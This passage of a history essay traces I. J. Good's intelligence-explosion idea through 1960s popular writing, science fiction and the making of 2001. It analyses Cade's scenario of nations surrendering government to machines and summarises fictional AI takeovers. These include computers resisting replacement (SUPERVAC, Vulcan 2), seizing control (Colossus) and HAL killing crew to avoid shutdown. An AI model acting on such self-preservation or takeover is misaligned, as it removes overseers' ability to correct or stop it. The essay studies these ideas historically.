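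A programmer can then combine F, F₁, F₂ and the rest into one program that prints everything any of them prints, but this program also has a Gödel statement that it can't print. Numbering the stages now requires numbers beyond all the whole numbers, which mathematicians call transfinite ordinals. Good illustrated this with a hierarchy of gods, in which each Zeus made the one before him. He thought that a good enough program could count as far into the transfinite as any person could. If so, defending Lucas requires showing that people can count further, which is a much less obvious claim than the one Lucas started with.

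Good admitted that he had made an error in the *New Scientist* article by assuming that the limited internal storage of a computer or a person would put some of these stages out of reach. Alan Tritter pointed out that this was wrong, because Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had shown that a universal computer needs only one binary digit of internal storage if it has an unlimited tape and enough symbols to write on it. Such a machine would be intolerably slow, but its speed does not limit what it can do in principle.

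Good came close to describing recursive self-improvement in the 1967 note, when he answered the complaint that a person can always improve on any given program. He replied that "the process for improving programs can presumably be programmed also". The example he had in mind is much weaker than an intelligence explosion. Each program in the endless series F, F₁, F₂ proves everything the last one did and something more, but C stays the same throughout, so the thousandth improvement is no larger or quicker than the first. Readers of *New Scientist* got an argument that a machine could equal a person, which an intelligence explosion requires, but they would have needed the anthology or the technical paper to learn why Good thought it important.

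### The galaxy as a nature reserve

In May 1964 Good gave an invited talk, "The Human Preserve", at a symposium on extraterrestrial life held by the Institute of Biology and the British Interplanetary Society, a group that promoted space travel. The talk appeared that year in a journal of the Royal Navy's scientific service and in 1965 in *Spaceflight*, the society's magazine. In June 1965 he published a related article, "Life outside the earth", in *The Listener*, the BBC's weekly, which appeared in Japanese translation in August. He returned to the subject in "The Cosmic Club" (1968) and "The Chief Entities" (1969). No other popular version of his ideas about machines appeared in so many places.

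Hugh Everett, the American physicist who proposed the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, had a copy of Good's talk "The Human Preserve" among his papers. Both men did work for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body serving the US government. Good consulted there from 1962 to 1964, according to a biographical sketch, *Irving John (Jack) Good*. Everett's biographer reports that Good speculated in the talk that telepathic "Chief Entities" secretly govern the galaxy and that, without them, self-replicating intelligent machines would have taken it over long ago.

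In *The Chief Entities*, a revision of the 1969 article, Good (1980) defined an ultraintelligent machine slightly more modestly than in the technical paper, as one that can perform every intellectual feat better than any human. He then gave general readers the full argument for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences, adding that a human committee might still give the machines some ethical guidance.

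Good then applied the loop to other planets. He estimated that the galaxy has at least a billion planetary systems and argued that life probably arises wherever conditions allow. Human technology is a few hundred years old and the galaxy is billions of years old, so nearly every civilisation that has reached our level must have done so millions of years ago. A civilisation 100 million years ahead of ours would have built its ultraintelligent machine about 100 million years ago, and within a thousand years its technology would have been beyond human imagination.

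Good thought many civilisations would have destroyed themselves, or become redundant after inventing their machines. He guessed that at least 10 per cent would achieve a planetary government and that at least 10 per cent of those would look after their resources. That leaves at least 1 per cent, or ten survivors if the galaxy had started with only a thousand civilisations. A single survivor could settle the galaxy, because its members, living almost for ever, could plan millions of years ahead and travel in short hops of a few light-years. Good put the galaxy's width at about 80,000 light-years, so settlers advancing at even a hundredth of the speed of light would cross it in eight million years.

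Good suggested that we see no extraterrestrials because we live in a galactic zoo, where we make "good material for doctoral theses" and the keepers stay hidden to avoid spoiling their statistics. The keepers might be machines, or hybrids he called "biomachines". He expected them to reveal themselves soon after people built an ultraintelligent machine, because humanity would otherwise become a nuisance. Or they might be waiting for the machines to take over, especially if they were machines themselves. The astronomer John Ball usually gets credit for the "zoo hypothesis", which he named in 1973, nine years after Good's talk.

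The argument is more interesting as a problem for the intelligence explosion than as a theory of aliens. If almost every technological civilisation soon builds an ultraintelligent machine, and an explosion always follows, the galaxy should be visibly full of the results, but it looks empty. One could conclude that technological civilisations are very rare, that they seldom get as far as such a machine, or that machine intelligence levels off. Good kept all his premises and explained the silence by adding hidden zookeepers. His main evidence for a peaceful galactic government was that nobody had yet annihilated us, which is also what we would expect if nobody is there.

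### What comes after biology?

Three books published in 1966 took up the same theme. Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway, an American writer on spaceflight, argued in *Intelligence in the Universe* that a species advanced enough for space travel would probably build automata more intelligent than itself. Biological intelligence would then be a brief stage, and much of the advanced intelligence in the universe would be artificial.

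The Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii and the American astronomer Carl Sagan discussed artificial intelligence at the end of *Intelligent Life in the Universe*, Sagan's much enlarged English version of Shklovskii's 1962 Russian book. They also treated intelligent machines as a possible later stage in a civilisation's history. Sagan marked his own additions in the text.

Neither book's argument depended on an intelligence explosion. Writers on extraterrestrial life considered periods of millions of years, over which even very slow progress produces enormous change. If engineers improved their machines by only 1 per cent a century, the machines would be about 10⁴³ times as capable after a million years. MacGowan and Ordway could therefore conclude that old civilisations are machine civilisations by assuming only that improvement continues, whether people or machines do the designing. Speed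 was central to Good's argument because he expected the change within his own lifetime and wanted people to prepare for it.

There is some evidence of contact between these writers and Good's circle. In his piece for *The Scientist Speculates*, which Good edited, Clarke used Shklovskii's estimate that a bright jet of matter in the galaxy M87 had released as much energy as ten million exploding stars. Clarke pointed out that this would require annihilating the mass of a hundred suns, and he wondered whether some intelligence had done it on purpose. So Good had come across Shklovskii's name at least four years before the English book. Good's own note on interstellar communication comes straight after Clarke's piece. But no document shows that Shklovskii, Sagan, MacGowan or Ordway had read Good on machines when they wrote their books.

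### Handing over the government

The third writer, C. Maxwell Cade, was British and was concerned with politics on Earth. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser quotes a long passage that he credits to Cade. It probably comes from *Other Worlds Than Ours*, Cade's book on life in the universe, though Muehlhauser's references don't list the book.

Cade expected political leaders to realise slowly that somebody could build a machine with superhuman thinking ability. Building one would take a major national effort, so any nation that did it would want full value from the machine and would use it for major policy decisions. The nation would then face what Cade called an "awful dilemma". If its leaders restricted the machine's information, its advice would be poor, but if they did not, they would in effect surrender control of the country to it.

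Cade thought competition between nations would sooner or later lead somebody to build a superior, unemotional intelligence, if not in the West then in a country more used to dictatorship, because any major nation that followed one would quickly come to dominate the world. The other nations would then have to choose between giving control to "mechanical ministers" and submitting to nations that already had. Cade expected this to end in a single dictatorship over the whole Earth.

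A nation that hands its government over to a machine gains dominance over a rival that keeps its human government. Each nation therefore does better by handing over, whatever the other does, and both end up under machines even if both would have preferred to stay as they were. This can happen without any machine rebelling or deceiving anyone. The nations can avoid it only if they reach an agreement that each side can check, or if the machines turn out to be less useful in government than Cade supposed.

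The final step in Cade's argument, from many mechanical governments to one, is weaker. If several nations have machines of roughly equal ability, none has an obvious advantage, and the result could be a balance of power. An intelligence explosion would be a reason to expect a single winner, since a nation whose machine began improving itself a few months early might pull far ahead. But Cade's machines do not improve themselves or design successors in the passage, and he derived the loss of human control from national rivalry alone.

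Cade's route to a single world authority is much grimmer than the summit of machines that Good imagined in 1962, and closer to the fears Good expressed in a 1998 note. Cade published in Britain soon after Good's talk to the Interplanetary Society and his article in *The Listener*, and wrote for much the same readers, so he could easily have known Good's views, though no document shows that he did. The novelist D. F. Jones also published a story about rival national supercomputers in 1966, but there is no sign that either man had read the other.

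### Clarke's obsolete humans

Few writers on these subjects had a larger audience than Clarke. In "The Obsolescence of Man", a chapter of *Profiles of the Future* (1962), his book about the limits of what technology might achieve, he argued that tools had helped to create the human species. Apes that took up sticks and stones came to depend on them, and evolution then favoured those with cleverer hands and larger brains. Clarke thought that tools would now replace humanity. He considered the hostile robots of comic strips absurd, and saw nothing to regret in humanity being a step towards something better.

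He expressed much the same view on British television in 1964, in an episode of the BBC's new science series *Horizon*. He called existing computers morons but expected that in another generation they would begin to think, and eventually outthink the people who made them. He suggested that biological evolution was nearly over and that a mechanical evolution thousands of times faster was beginning.

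Clarke's claim about speed is closer to what Butler had written in 1863 than to an intelligence explosion. Engineers had already improved computers far faster than natural selection ever improved a brain, and they could go on doing so without help from intelligent machines. Clarke did not argue in the broadcast that better machines would be better at designing machines. A viewer would have heard that machines were going to succeed people, perhaps within a lifetime or two, but not about the feedback loop that made Good expect a sudden change.

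Good edited the anthology to which Clarke contributed, so he certainly knew Clarke's work. The editors collected the pieces during 1961, and both books came out in 1962. Given these dates, either man could have influenced the other, but Clarke had other sources for the idea of machine successors, above all the science fiction he had read since boyhood. His later use of Good's name in *2001: A Space Odyssey* is firm evidence that he knew of Good by 1968.

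Clarke did not believe the thinking machine was close to completion. In a later essay, *The Mind of the Machine*, he discussed Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. He complained that success on one narrow subject proves little except that most conversation takes little intelligence. In his view, a proper test would cover all human affairs, and the machines of the day soon gave themselves away with irrelevant, mechanical replies.

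American business readers met the subject in October 1964, when *Fortune* ran a long feature on artificial intelligence. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) opened with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of the science fiction magazines. It presented the computer as the first invention to show something of what people call intelligence in one another, and so as a new reason for an ancient fear. This opening suggests that by 1964 the magazine's executive readers knew the fear of machines overtaking people well enough to need no explanation.

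### Lem's black boxes

In the same year, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem published *Summa Technologiae*, a non-fiction book of about 600 pages on the long-term future of technology. Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, quotes the book's main passages on machine intelligence.

Lem began with a worry that science would outgrow the supply of talented people, because knowledge and the number of scientists needed to produce it were both growing exponentially. One solution was an "intelligence amplifier", a term he took from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. In 1956 Ashby had argued that solving a problem amounts to selecting the right answer from many possibilities. A device that produces possibilities at random and keeps those that pass a test can therefore find answers that its designer could not. The designer has to know how to recognise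 a good answer, which is often much easier than thinking of one.

Lem suggested that people could build such an amplifier without understanding how it worked, treating it as a "black box" and judging it by its results. He knew this was possible because human beings are black boxes themselves. People act without knowing how their brains work, and nobody designed the brain or calculated its structure in advance.

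Lem illustrated the route from simple machine to thinking machine with a giant gramophone that holds a hundred trillion (10¹⁴) recorded answers. When someone asks a question, the gramophone plays the matching answer without understanding it. Even if the recordings covered every sensible question, the machine would run into trouble when an answer also depended on the previous question, because it would need a recording for each pair of questions, or 10²⁸. The designer therefore starts to improve the machine, so that it can recognise differently worded versions of one question, link facts and draw conclusions. After enough redesigns it is an ordinary intelligent machine, and Lem thought there was no exact point at which it began to think.

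In this story a human designer makes each improvement. Lem put more faith in evolution, which had produced working organisms without understanding anything. He expected a successful thinking machine to work approximately, "more or less", rather than by strict logic, because evolution had produced approximate devices first and they were presumably easier to make. He saw promise in Rosenblatt's perceptrons, whose randomly connected units could learn to recognise digits and letters, and hoped that their successors might help explain intuition. Good had been much less enthusiastic about the perceptron in 1959.

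Lem also thought that beings more intelligent than humans were possible. He believed human intelligence came from a process of elimination that acted on a few characteristics about a million years ago, and saw no reason why that process should have produced the best possible mind. He thought people could imitate natural processes or reach the same results by other means. Good similarly argued that the limits of the human brain need not apply to machines.

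But Lem's route makes an intelligence explosion harder to explain. Good's 1962 scheme depended on teaching the machine how it was built, which is impossible if nobody understands how it works. The machine might study itself, as people study the brain, but people have had brains for a very long time without learning to design better ones. Progress could continue by selection, with people or machines testing many variants and keeping the best, and cleverer machines might devise better tests. The speed of progress would then depend on how quickly they could make and test the variants, and Lem's general argument for evolved machines gives no reason to expect the gains to speed up.

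He also rejected most of the usual fears. He thought that nobody would build artificial people, because nobody would need them, and that machines would not revolt against humanity. Both fears, in his view, came from imagining that machines would think as people do. He expected instead "surprises, problems, and dangers that we cannot even imagine today". He argued similarly about extraterrestrial intelligence, suggesting that people fail to notice it because its behaviour does not match what they expect. Good and Cade, by contrast, described futures with recognisable politics, such as summit meetings, ministers and police forces.

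Lem was confident that machines would not revolt, but that doesn't address Cade's scenario, in which machines take over without revolting because governments keep asking them for decisions. It also doesn't address Good's 1959 worry about what aims people would give the machines, since a machine that thinks in an alien way could do harm while carrying out its instructions perfectly. Lem left room for such dangers in his remark about surprises.

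Lem's book came out before Good's 1965 paper and before the German and French translations of *The Scientist Speculates*, so he can't have drawn on any of them. He followed the cybernetics literature closely and could have seen the English edition or the IBM report, but no document shows that he did. The work of Ashby and Rosenblatt accounts for most of what he wrote about thinking machines.

Lem is also unlikely to have passed much on to English-speaking readers in the 1960s, since the first complete English translation of his book appeared only in 2014. Brown recounts that the book received little attention, which Lem still lamented thirty years later. Lem admitted that he hadn't been entirely sure what he was trying to accomplish.

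## What did science fiction of the 1960s do with the idea?

Just after describing the intelligence explosion in his 1965 paper, Good called it curious that people made the point so seldom outside science fiction, and added that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". His one example was the machine that refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job, but he gave no title or author. He can't have been thinking of the well-known computer novels of 1966, because he made his last changes to the paper in May 1964, according to a note on its dates reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

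### The machine that kept its job

The best candidate is Jackson W. Granholm's "The Day of Reckoning," published in July 1956 in *Computers and Automation*, an American magazine for people who worked with computers. Ptak (2011) says Granholm based the story on his own experience with a big machine at Boeing.

In the story, a research institution has just finished SUPERVAC, the largest and fastest computer in the world. At a meeting to celebrate its first month of operation, a Dr Reebe proposes that the staff let calculators take over the work of designing calculators. He covers a blackboard with equations, graduate students help turn them into code, and one October morning the staff ask SUPERVAC for the detailed design of a superior successor. It calculates for twelve and a half hours, behaving more and more erratically and repeatedly rechecking its data. Then it prints "Reckon have excellent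 position here. Not wish relinquish it at this time." and stops.

Good told the same joke as Granholm, though he wrote of a job rather than a position. He also knew the magazine. A note to his 1962 chapter cites his own article on whether machines could make probability judgements, which the magazine had printed in 1959. That doesn't prove he had read an issue from three years before his article, and the joke is simple enough for another writer to have told it too.

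Reebe wants the machine to design the "optimum calculator" as well as a successor. His plan assumes that a best possible design exists and that a machine could reach it in a single calculation. Good's argument assumes the opposite, that each machine leaves plenty of room for a better one.

SUPERVAC's refusal also raises a harder problem than Good allowed for. He proposed to avoid such a refusal by letting the machine improve itself instead of replacing itself. But a machine that changes "out of all recognition" may end up with different aims, so a machine that cares about its present aims has a reason to hesitate to do either. An explosion can start only if each machine is willing to take this risk or knows how to pass its aims on intact.

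### How rare the idea was in fiction

Machines designing better machines were less common in science fiction than Good's remark suggests. In *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey for *Computers and Automation*, Ascher (1962) listed 28 novels and stories, from Butler's *Erewhon* to work published that year. She sorted them under headings such as the destruction of humanity, creativity, elections and chess, but had no heading for machines that design machines.

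She also thought that domination by machines was no longer a major theme. One reason she gave was that many writers had adopted Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. In most of the stories on her list, people were responsible for ideas and decisions. In H. Beam Piper's "Graveyard of Dreams" (1958), people on one planet are searching for a giant computer that they believe an army left behind. A young man who has studied computers on Earth comes home knowing that a computer "only knows what's fed to it", a cliché that Good set out to discredit in 1962.

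One story on the list raises Good's concern about what goals machines should have. In George R. Price's "The Maker of Computing Machines" (1957), a Maker builds a series of computers that can pursue goals, judge their own success and modify their goals. By the time he sees that the next series will need the goal of benevolence, the existing machines have invented hideous weapons and are about to destroy one another. The story is a parable about humanity, and the Maker does all the designing, but it illustrates the danger of giving machines good goals only after giving them abilities.

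Ascher acknowledged that her survey was incomplete. She left out Granholm's story, although she cited six others from the same magazine. She also left out Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956), a clear example of machines designing their successors. In the story's far future, each great computer designs and builds a more capable one, which absorbs its data and personality. Each spends a million years or more gathering the information it needs to build its successor, so the story describes recursive self-improvement that is too slow to be an explosion.

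### Machines that wake up

The superhuman computers in mid-1960s science fiction mostly became intelligent by accident. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), the authority that governs a penal colony on the Moon keeps adding equipment to its one large computer rather than buying another. By its third year, the computer has about one and a half times as many electronic neurons as a human brain has neurons, and it becomes conscious. Only Mannie, the technician who repairs it, notices. He names it Mike and discovers that it is lonely and likes practical jokes.

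Mike joins the colonists' revolt against Earth. It calculates the odds of success, runs the conspirators' communications, invents a human leader to present to the public and aims the rocks that the colonists hurl at Earth. The colony wins its independence, but after an attack from Earth Mike never speaks again. The computer still works, but Mannie doesn't know whether his friend is dead.

Arthur C. Clarke had used the same mechanism in "Dial F for Frankenstein", which *Playboy* published in January 1965. Satellites link the world's telephone exchanges into a single network with more switches than a brain has neurons, and it comes to life. In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), America, Russia and China build underground computers to run a world war that has become too complicated for people, and keep adding parts until the machines honeycomb the planet. One of them,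 AM, becomes conscious, absorbs the others and kills everyone except five people, whom it tortures for 109 years. Ted, the narrator, and Ellen kill the other three captives to free them, and Ted then kills Ellen. AM turns him into a soft, mouthless creature that can't harm itself.

In these stories, no one designs the machine to think, which makes it hard to go on to argue that a thinking machine could design a better one. Nobody knows what made the machine intelligent, so nobody, including the machine, has a method to repeat. If size were enough, a machine could become more intelligent by acquiring more parts, as Good suggested in his reply to the story about the job. Mike never tries this, although he has a friend who repairs computers. AM already fills the Earth, and it hates people partly because they gave it a vast mind and nothing to do with it.

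### Machines that govern

Philip K. Dick and D. F. Jones were more interested in how people come to hand over power. In Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960), expanded from a 1956 magazine story, a world government called Unity, formed after an atomic war, leaves policy decisions to a computer, Vulcan 3, on the theory that a machine has no selfish interests. Unity's director, Jason Dill, controls what information the computer receives. On the advice of its predecessor, Vulcan 2, he withholds all news of the Healers, a movement that wants to overthrow the machines. Vulcan 3 infers from the gaps that someone is hiding something. It secretly builds flying metal "hammers" as its eyes and weapons, and goes to war.

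In 1960 Dick dramatised the dilemma that Cade described six years later, in which a government must either withhold information from its machine or surrender control to it. In Dick's version, withholding information also fails, because a clever enough machine can reason about what is missing.

A rebel official, William Barris, eventually destroys Vulcan 3. The Healers turn out to have been the work of Vulcan 2, which did not want its successor to replace it. This is Granholm's joke turned into a plot, though the old machine fights its successor instead of refusing to design it, and I have found no

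 sign that Dick knew the earlier story.

Jones, a British novelist and Royal Navy veteran, set *Colossus* (1966) in a Cold War much like the real one. The United States of North America seals a computer inside a mountain, gives it sole control of the nuclear missiles and makes it impossible to switch off, so that no president can fire in panic. Colossus soon announces that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and demands a link. The two machines start by exchanging elementary arithmetic and within hours are working on mathematics beyond anything their makers know. When the governments cut the link, each machine launches a missile. The governments restore the link, and the machines merge and take command of the world. Colossus tells its designer, Charles Forbin, that he will come to respect and even love it, and he answers that he never will.

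Good had described nearly the same merger of an American and a Russian machine in 1962, but he presented it as a route to world government, while Jones portrayed it as a catastrophe. Jones could have bought Good's anthology in a London bookshop, but there is no evidence that he did.

Colossus learns very quickly, and near the end of the novel it orders a larger installation on the Isle of Wight. But it takes control with the missiles it already has, and a much less intelligent machine with the same missiles and the same willingness to use them could have made the same threats. The novel is therefore further from an intelligence explosion than Muehlhauser makes it sound in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, where he describes a superpower's computer that improves itself enough to take control of the planet.

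### Machines as the next stage of evolution

Frank Herbert's *Destination: Void* (1966) is the most technical of these books. A starship is carrying about three thousand sleeping colonists to Tau Ceti. Disembodied human brains run its systems, and when the last of them fails, the four people awake must build an artificial consciousness or die. Their superiors arranged the emergency. An earlier project on Earth succeeded, and the island where it took place vanished, so the planners now send the work into deep space and give one crew member the means to destroy the ship.

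For most of the novel, the crew argue about what consciousness is while they wire up circuits. They succeed all at once, and the ship instantly takes them to a habitable planet and tells them to decide how they will worship it. Herbert skips every stage between a working machine and a god. A reader could imagine an intelligence explosion there, but Herbert does not describe one.

The Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén, who won a Nobel Prize in 1970, took the opposite approach and told the story as slow history. He published *The Tale of the Big Computer* (Alfvén, 1966) under the pen name Olof Johannesson, and an English edition followed in 1968. A narrator in the far future explains that the purpose of human evolution was to produce computers. The machines relieve people first of routine mental work and then "of the burden of thought itself". They multiply, and each generation is more complex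 and better at hard problems. People abolish cities and parliaments because computers make both unnecessary. Then a power struggle among the people who run the system brings it down, and most of the population dies. The survivors rebuild the computers so that they can maintain and reproduce themselves, and after that the computers hardly need people.

The book is a satire on administrators, and its machines take over because they are convenient. Alfvén's computers improve from generation to generation, like Good's, but they do so gradually, and society has plenty of time to adapt to each stage. The narrator describes the long period up to the present as a "symbiosis" between people and computers. Good also expected such a partnership, but only as a short stage before the first ultraintelligent machine.

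Lem's fiction was more doubtful about progress. In "Lymphater's Formula" (1961), a scientist builds a mind that surpasses humanity and tells him that people were only an intermediate step, needed because biological evolution could not produce such a mind directly. He destroys it, and it does not resist because it knows that somebody else will build it again. In *The Invincible* (1964), the crew of a spaceship find a planet where abandoned robots have evolved by natural selection for millions of years. The large, clever machines have died out, and the winners are tiny metal flies that are almost mindless alone but gather into clouds when threatened and erase the memories of anything that attacks them.

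*The Invincible* is the strongest challenge to the design argument in the decade's fiction. Good assumed that the process would select for intelligence, because designers would choose better designers. In the novel, machines selected for survival improve for millions of years without becoming more intelligent. This challenge applies more to von Neumann's self-reproducing automata than to Good's machine, which would design its successor deliberately. The novel was not translated into English until 1973, and "Lymphater's Formula" not until 2021.

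| Work | What makes the machine intelligent | Does it design a better machine? | Who is in control at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vulcan's Hammer* | It becomes self-aware while governing | No, but it builds itself weapons | People |
| "Lymphater's Formula" | A scientist designs it | No | People, for the time being |
| *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* | Added parts | No | The Moon's colonists |
| *Colossus* | Its makers' design, then rapid learning | It orders a larger installation | The machine |
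| *Destination: Void* | Its crew build a consciousness | No | The machine |
| *The Tale of the Big Computer* | Generations of improvement | Gradually, over a long history | The machines |
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | Added parts | No, but it absorbs its rivals | The machine |

Colossus and Alfvén's computers come closest to the argument that better designers produce still better designers at an increasing speed, but neither book contains it in full. The machines win in four of the seven works, usually because people have already given them weapons, a ship or the administration of society.

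### Who read these stories

Most of the English-language stories first reached readers through the same few magazines. Frederik Pohl edited both *Galaxy* and *If*, which between them published a shorter version of Herbert's novel in August 1965, began serializing Heinlein's in December 1965 and ran Ellison's story in March 1967. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention voted Hugo awards to Heinlein's novel and Ellison's story, so committed fans knew both. Dick's book first appeared as half of a cheap paperback, with a John Brunner novel printed upside down behind it.

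Engineers and programmers also read such fiction in *Computers and Automation*, which ran it alongside technical articles. The issue with Granholm's story also contained recruiting advertisements for work on missiles and nuclear aircraft, and a paper on rounding errors. The magazine had also printed a version of Asimov's "Franchise", in which a computer chooses a president by questioning a single voter, and later published a correction because it had omitted the credit to *If*. Its readers therefore had a fair chance of encountering jokes about machine successors several years before Good forecast them.

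The general public read milder stories. Ascher thought the most widely circulated story on her list was probably one from the *Saturday Evening Post* of January 1961, in which a woman trying to return a mistaken tax refund of $86.16 discovers that the head of the tax service is a computer. She also quoted a local newspaper that reassured anxious readers in 1961 that "one can always pull out the plug". Heinlein's colonists, Jones's governments and Dick's officials would all have found that hard to do, and in 1970 Good explained why it might fail.

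### A chimpanzee with a library in its head

Vernor Vinge, an American who later became a mathematician and computer scientist, wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, during his last year of high school. *Analog* published it in March 1966. He was interested in what he called intelligence amplification, making a person cleverer by connecting the brain to a computer. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he explains that he saw memory as only the retrieval of information, so he reasoned that hardware ought to be able to help. He was not the first person to write about a direct link between mind and computer, though he had thought he might be. In *time will tell*, an interview with 3:AM, he names Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" (1962) as the earliest such story he knows.

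He planned the story around a human hero, with experiments on chimpanzees as background. When he described the plot to his younger sister, she said it sounded pretty dull except for the part about the chimpanzee. He decided to write the chimpanzee's story first and save the "important" one for later.

The chimpanzee is Norman Simmons, who lives in a secret government complex in tunnels under Michigan. Scientists have connected his brain by radio to an advanced optical computer, and programmed the computer to work the way his mind does. He is about as mature as a nine-year-old, and would rather read science fiction than study. To program his computer, the scientists had to link it to Files Central, which holds all the information the US government possesses, and they accidentally left the link in place. Norman starts getting top marks without working, and when he realises that the authorities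 have found out, he packs his favourite books and a typewriter and runs for the border.

The general in charge discovers the leak from a routine statistic. Files Central normally answers about 10¹⁰ bits of queries a day. Over ten days the figure rises past 10¹² and then to 10¹⁴, until the machine has given out nearly 10¹⁵ bits, its entire contents. At the normal rate, that would have taken about 270 years.

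Facts enter Norman's mind faster than he can sort them, and when he needs a password he gets a paragraph of matrix algebra from a secret report. He steals a light aircraft after recalling its specifications, but he pulls the nose up too steeply and stalls it, because knowing the manual has not taught him to fly. Vinge had noticed that giving a mind access to more information does not automatically give it good judgement.

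Norman designs nothing, so the story contains no explosion either. But intelligence amplification could also lead to one, because the design argument works equally well whether the superhuman designer is a machine or a person connected to one. An engineer whose mind a computer had improved could design a better computer, connect to it, and then design a better one still. A critic at The Alexandrian reads the story as showing that when science creates the first truly superhuman intellect, the result is incomprehensible. That reading fits Vinge's later views better than it fits the story, which is mostly a chase. In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke for *Strange Horizons*, Vinge said only that the ending mentions some of the consequences and how radically things might change.

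Vinge could not have taken the idea from Good's paper when he wrote the story, because Good did not finish a draft until April 1963. In the same interview, Vinge said he had "discovered" the paper, which suggests that he came across it afterwards.

### The story nobody could write

Vinge tried to write something like a sequel to his chimpanzee story, about the first human with an amplified mind. He recalled years later that John W. Campbell, who had bought the first story for *Analog*, rejected the new one with a letter telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. This account comes only from Vinge, but it's consistent with Campbell's own fiction. In his 1932 story about machines that build better machines, Campbell described the final beings from the outside and said very little about their thoughts.

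Campbell's objection is that a novelist has to decide what each character does next. If a character is cleverer than any human being, the right decision is one that no human being, including the novelist, would think of.

Writers can fake some kinds of superior intelligence. Arthur Conan Doyle made Sherlock Holmes brilliant by inventing the solution first and planting the clues afterwards. If an author spends a week on a reply that a character gives in one second, the character appears to think roughly 600,000 times as fast as the author. A writer with a reference library can fake a perfect memory, as Vinge did for Norman. These methods work for a mind that is like ours but quicker or better informed, which Vinge later called weakly superhuman. They do not help with ideas that people could not have at any speed. The narrator of Daniel Keyes's "Flowers for Algernon" (1959) writes his own account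 of an operation that makes him a genius, but the story does not break Campbell's rule, because Keyes kept him within the human range. Keyes gave most of the emotional weight to the narrator's rise and decline.

Science fiction writers in 1966 generally avoided the problem of portraying a superhuman mind by limiting what the reader sees of it. Heinlein gave Mike a childlike sense of humour, so the most capable mind in the book needs human friends to explain which jokes are funny. Jones had Colossus communicate in short commands. Herbert ended his novel almost as soon as the ship woke up. Ellison gave AM hatred, an emotion everybody understands, and explained that it is cruel because it cannot do anything more interesting. These machines are therefore easier to understand than Good's argument implies, and readers who met the idea only in fiction could easily have concluded that a superhuman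 machine would be like a lonely child or a dictator.

An intelligence explosion makes the difficulty worse because the familiar setting is lost too. A story set a century later would take place in a world redesigned many times by minds far beyond ours. Vinge told Blaschke that he wanted to write about interstellar empires but had come to think they belonged to a time after humanity, when neither he nor his readers could follow events. He noticed other writers adding some reason why superhuman minds had not appeared, or had to stay offstage, so that the story could still be about people.

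This may be part of the reason so few stories contain the full design argument. A simpler explanation for most of the 1966 books is that their authors were writing about the Cold War, bureaucracy or God and needed only one superhuman machine. Vinge is the only one of these writers known to have described running into the problem while trying to write the next story.

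## How much of the idea got into 2001: A Space Odyssey and other films?

Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* opened in April 1968. In it, a computer called HAL 9000 runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. HAL predicts that a component will fail, but the two waking astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, can find no fault in it, and an identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL has made a mistake. The astronauts agree in private to disconnect HAL if it turns out to be wrong. HAL reads their lips, kills Poole and three hibernating crew members, and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. Bowman forces his way in and shuts down HAL's higher functions one by one.

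Kubrick wrote the script with Clarke and consulted Good and Marvin Minsky, a leading artificial intelligence researcher at MIT. No other filmmaker of the decade is known to have had such direct access to the idea of an intelligence explosion, yet HAL, the computer in *2001*, does not improve itself or design a successor.

### Who advised Kubrick, and when

Kubrick approached Clarke in March 1964, and by July 1965 they had a full screenplay. *What was HAL?* (Abrams, 2017) established from Kubrick's papers that the ship's computer in this version was called Athena. The first technical advice on the computer came from IBM, largely through Frederick Ordway, a space scientist from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and co-author of *Intelligence in the Universe*. Ordway wrote to IBM to ask whether artificial intelligence would be feasible by 2001, according to University of the Arts London's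 *IBM*, a catalogue entry for a file in the Kubrick archive. IBM replied with an elaborate plan for Athena, including sketches of its interior. Kubrick wanted a simpler computer room, with devices that actors could use in action scenes. Ordway reported that Kubrick's emphasis was on "hard-ware, hardware, hardware".

In September 1965 Kubrick also sent a memo to Roger Caras, the vice-president of his production company, asking for "a mad computer expert" to help with dialogue and jargon. He wanted someone who was thinking about the future of computers and hoped that IBM could supply one in England. BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks 'mad computer expert'* reproduces the memo.

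Good's correspondence with Kubrick began less than eight weeks later, on 14 November 1965, and ran until 13 February 1968, according to University of the Arts London's *Good, John*. Good fitted the description in the memo, but nothing shows that he was contacted because of it. One of their topics was "algorithmic computers". Clarke and Kubrick said that HAL stood for "Heuristically programmed ALgorithmic computer", and the computer got that name between the Athena screenplay and a draft of February 1966. Good may have had some part in the name, but the catalogue does not record who used the word "algorithmic" first.

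The same file contains letters from Ordway and a copy of "The Human Preserve", Good's talk on extraterrestrial life and ultraintelligent machines, so Kubrick had a version of the idea written by Good himself. That doesn't prove he read it, but he read a great deal for his films. He told Gelmis, in *The Film Director as Superstar*, that he had gone through several hundred books for his next project, a life of Napoleon.

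Accounts of Good's work on the film disagree. According to Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam*, he went briefly to Hollywood in 1967 to advise Kubrick. *Professor Jack Good*, the *Daily Telegraph*'s obituary, calls the job one of his first assignments in America. But Good moved to Virginia only in July 1967, a year after Kubrick finished filming the actors. Kubrick made the film in England and told Gelmis that he spent most of the time from June 1966 to early March 1968 on its 205 special effects shots. He added the last shot at the studio in Hollywood only days before the film was ready to open.

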